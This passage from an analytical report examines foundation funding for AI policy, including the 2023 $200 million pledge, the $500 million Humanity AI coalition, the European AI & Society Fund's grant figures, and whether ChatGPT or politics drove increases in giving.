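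These figures are an upper limit on AI giving, because most of the programmes covered technology policy in general. The range may also include Open Philanthropy's budget, because the researchers discussed it alongside the other American foundations.

The interviews also showed that most of the American foundations had already shifted from funding research towards using its findings to change policy and practice. Existential-risk funders made a similar shift after the release of ChatGPT, but these foundations had done so without any such event.

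### The joint pledge of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten American foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. She announced the American safety institute at the same time, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The foundations were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Heising-Simons, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund.

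The ten foundations adopted five priorities that Harris had named: protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, helping workers, making AI companies more accountable, and supporting international rules. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* mentions work against election disinformation, research on monopoly in the technology industry, and efforts to give workers a say in how their employers use AI. The joint announcement set no end date and did not break down the $200 million by foundation.

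Much of the money may not have been new. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) presented the $200 million as money the coalition was going to invest. But MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said that members were "already investing" more than that amount. Ford described its examples as ongoing work built on years of investment, and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had begun distributing grants. MacArthur's version is more believable because a foundation has little reason to make its own pledge sound less impressive.

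The 2021 budgets also suggest that the foundations could have met the pledge without increasing their spending. If each of the ten spent between $3 million and $14 million a year, together they spent between $30 million and $140 million. At those rates, $200 million would cover roughly one and a half to seven years of existing programmes.

Politics clearly influenced the pledge's timing and priorities. The Kapor Foundation said the effort was meant to work in tandem with President Biden's executive order, which he had signed two days earlier. This does not show that politics increased the amount.

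### Humanity AI

The next joint commitment, Humanity AI, was larger. Ten foundations launched it on 14 October 2025 to spend $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Six of them had joined the 2023 pledge: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The other four were Mellon, Doris Duke, Lumina and the Siegel Family Endowment. Because the two groups share members and the 2023 pledge had no end date, adding the two sums could count some grants twice.

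MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions about AI to a handful of companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) explained that each member of the coalition must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The coalition's examples of security problems were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, whereas Coefficient Giving worries about engineered pandemics.

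The coalition promised "new investments", but members were to make some of the grants through their own programmes. Outsiders can't easily tell such a grant from one the foundation would have made anyway. An even split would come to $10 million a year for each member, within the range of American budgets in 2021 and up to double what MacArthur's technology programme spent then. Arts and education funders are more likely to be adding something new, although they could also relabel a grant for a school project that happens to involve AI.

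The coalition's pooled fund is easier to track. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the fund made its first grants, totalling $8 million, in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call. Together these are 3.6% of the $500 million. Of the $8 million, ten organisations received $500,000 each, and the remaining $3 million went to a programme that will begin by holding discussions in public libraries about how people's communities should use AI.

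Under the counting rule used for Open Philanthropy's grants, only three of these grants clearly pay for AI governance. They support the AI Now Institute's policy research, the Center for Democracy and Technology's work on laws and regulations, and the Council on Foreign Relations' policy analysis. Together they total $1.5 million, less than a fifth of the $8 million. Some others are borderline. Partnership on AI (2026), for instance, wants to assess AI agents early enough to inform regulation, but it also works on business practices. The grants for journalist training and for an art and technology project do not count. If the rest of the $500 million follows the same pattern, most of it will not go to AI policy.

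### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund, called the European AI Fund until 2023, has a longer record but involves much smaller sums. It pools money from foundations and gives it to civil society groups that work on AI policy. Ford, Mozilla and Open Society Foundations were already members in 2022.

| Year | Amount | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | About €1.8 million | €1.55 million for 16 organisations, and grants on the use of technology in the pandemic |
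| 2022 | €2.46 million | €1.9 million for 14 new organisations over two years, and €0.56 million to extend the first 16 grants |
| 2023 | €1.8 million | Support for 38 organisations, possibly including payments on earlier grants |
| 2024 | €3.5 million | New grants to organisations and fellows |
| 2025 | €2.4 million | New grants, including 15 for holding people to account for harm from AI |

The figure for the first 16 organisations comes from the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*, and the rest of the 2021 total follows from the European AI & Society Fund's cumulative figures. The later amounts come from its *Annual Report December 2021* (2023), *Annual report 2023* (2024), *Our impact in 2024* and *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*.

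By this measure the fund gave no more in 2025 than in 2022, when it chose its grantees before ChatGPT came out. But in 2025, 18 organisations were also using an 18-month renewal worth €1.89 million, announced the year before in the European AI & Society Fund's *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*. If the 2025 grants last two years, like those of 2022, the fund's support rose from about €1.2 million a year in 2022 to about €2.5 million a year by 2025.

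Contributions to the fund grew faster. Its partners gave about €2 million in 2023. After the 2024 launch it raised €10 million in 18 months, or about €6.7 million a year, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. In May 2022 the partners had agreed to renew their support and aimed to increase it by at least 20%, but the later sums far exceeded that. Some of the extra money may have come out of the partners' own programmes, and they may pay it over several years. Still, this is the best evidence that donors outside the existential-risk group sped up their giving after ChatGPT.

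The European AI & Society Fund also gave political reasons for its expansion. In *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone*, the fund's director, Catherine Miller, said Europe's leaders were alert to the harms of AI and called this "our window of opportunity". But the fund had used almost the same phrase in its 2021 study, when the EU had just proposed its AI Act, and again in its report on 2023. Kingdon expected policy windows to close quickly, so either several opened in a row as the Act moved from proposal to enforcement, or the phrase had become standard fundraising language.

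Much of the work concerned people already affected by AI. In Rotterdam, an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud had wrongly flagged many young single mothers who spoke little Dutch. Algorithm Audit, a grantee, then wrote conditions for using such systems responsibly, and the Dutch digitalisation ministry accepted them. By the fund's own account, its grantees also helped win partial bans on social scoring and predictive policing in the AI Act.

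### Where the two groups met

The Packard Foundation belonged to both American coalitions and also paid for work on catastrophic risk. It gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety 12-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy also funded the dialogues' organiser. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under a programme on democracy, rights and governance. The change may mean that Packard came to see the dialogues as part of its regular work, although it also halved the grant. Packard had also supported the Horizon fellowship earlier.

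Other foundations also mentioned severe risks in their statements. In 2023 Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network wrote in the network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* about steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". In Brussels, funders paid for similar work whether or not they started from existential risk. The European fund gave the Center for Democracy and Technology an extra grant in 2023 so that civil society groups could make their case on the AI Act to national governments. A year later, Longview funded other groups to help draft the code of practice under the Act.

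These contacts mean that the foundations are not a fully separate comparison group, but the known sums are tiny. Packard's $450,000 is less than 0.1% of Humanity AI's pledge, so any giving that the foundations copied from existential-risk funders can't account for much of their total.

### Problems with the comparison

The foundations may instead have reacted against existential-risk funders. Politico's article on Open Philanthropy's fellows appeared weeks before the 2023 pledge, and critics quoted in it feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias and privacy. Foundations that shared this fear had a reason to give more. But ten foundations and the White House had probably started planning before the article appeared, and the statements from both coalitions criticise AI companies, not other donors.

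A bigger problem is that the foundations' giving was already rising. American budgets had grown before 2021, and the European partners planned their increase six months before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's governance grants were also already growing in 2022. Only a faster rise than before would show that ChatGPT or the politics that followed made a difference. The European fund's contributions did rise faster, but nobody can tell whether the American foundations' giving did, because neither coalition published yearly totals for AI policy from before and after 2022.

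The group of foundations changed more than its arguments did. Ford and MacArthur were funding work on bias, accountability and civil rights before ChatGPT and still are. Events outside AI can also change these budgets, and the murder of George Floyd in 2020 had led several foundations to give more for work on racial bias in AI. Mellon and Doris Duke had a new reason to join in 2025, because AI could by then imitate the work of the artists and writers they support. The technology may have influenced them more than any government action.

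If funders focused on existential risk and funders with other concerns both gave more, FTX's collapse and arguments about extinction can't be the only causes. But the comparison doesn't show that a change in politics caused the increase. ChatGPT could have persuaded both kinds of funder directly, because it made AI's effects on jobs, elections and art easier to see and made powerful AI seem closer. A rising stock market could also have increased both groups' budgets.

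There is some evidence that funders go where governments are making decisions. In 2021 MacArthur told the European fund's researchers that it was considering grants in Europe because governments there were so active in regulating technology, and it joined the fund in 2023. However, MacArthur's interest began before ChatGPT and was more about where to give than how much.

The dates of the American commitments fit less well. Humanity AI launched nine months after Harris left office and President Trump revoked the order that the 2023 pledge was meant to complement. If a receptive federal government had been the main reason for giving, the larger commitment should have come first. Public concern fits the dates somewhat better. Humanity AI cited a Pew survey from June 2025 in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in August 2023. Steady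 concern could keep foundations interested after politicians had turned to other issues, but it can't by itself explain why foundations promised more in 2025 than in 2023.
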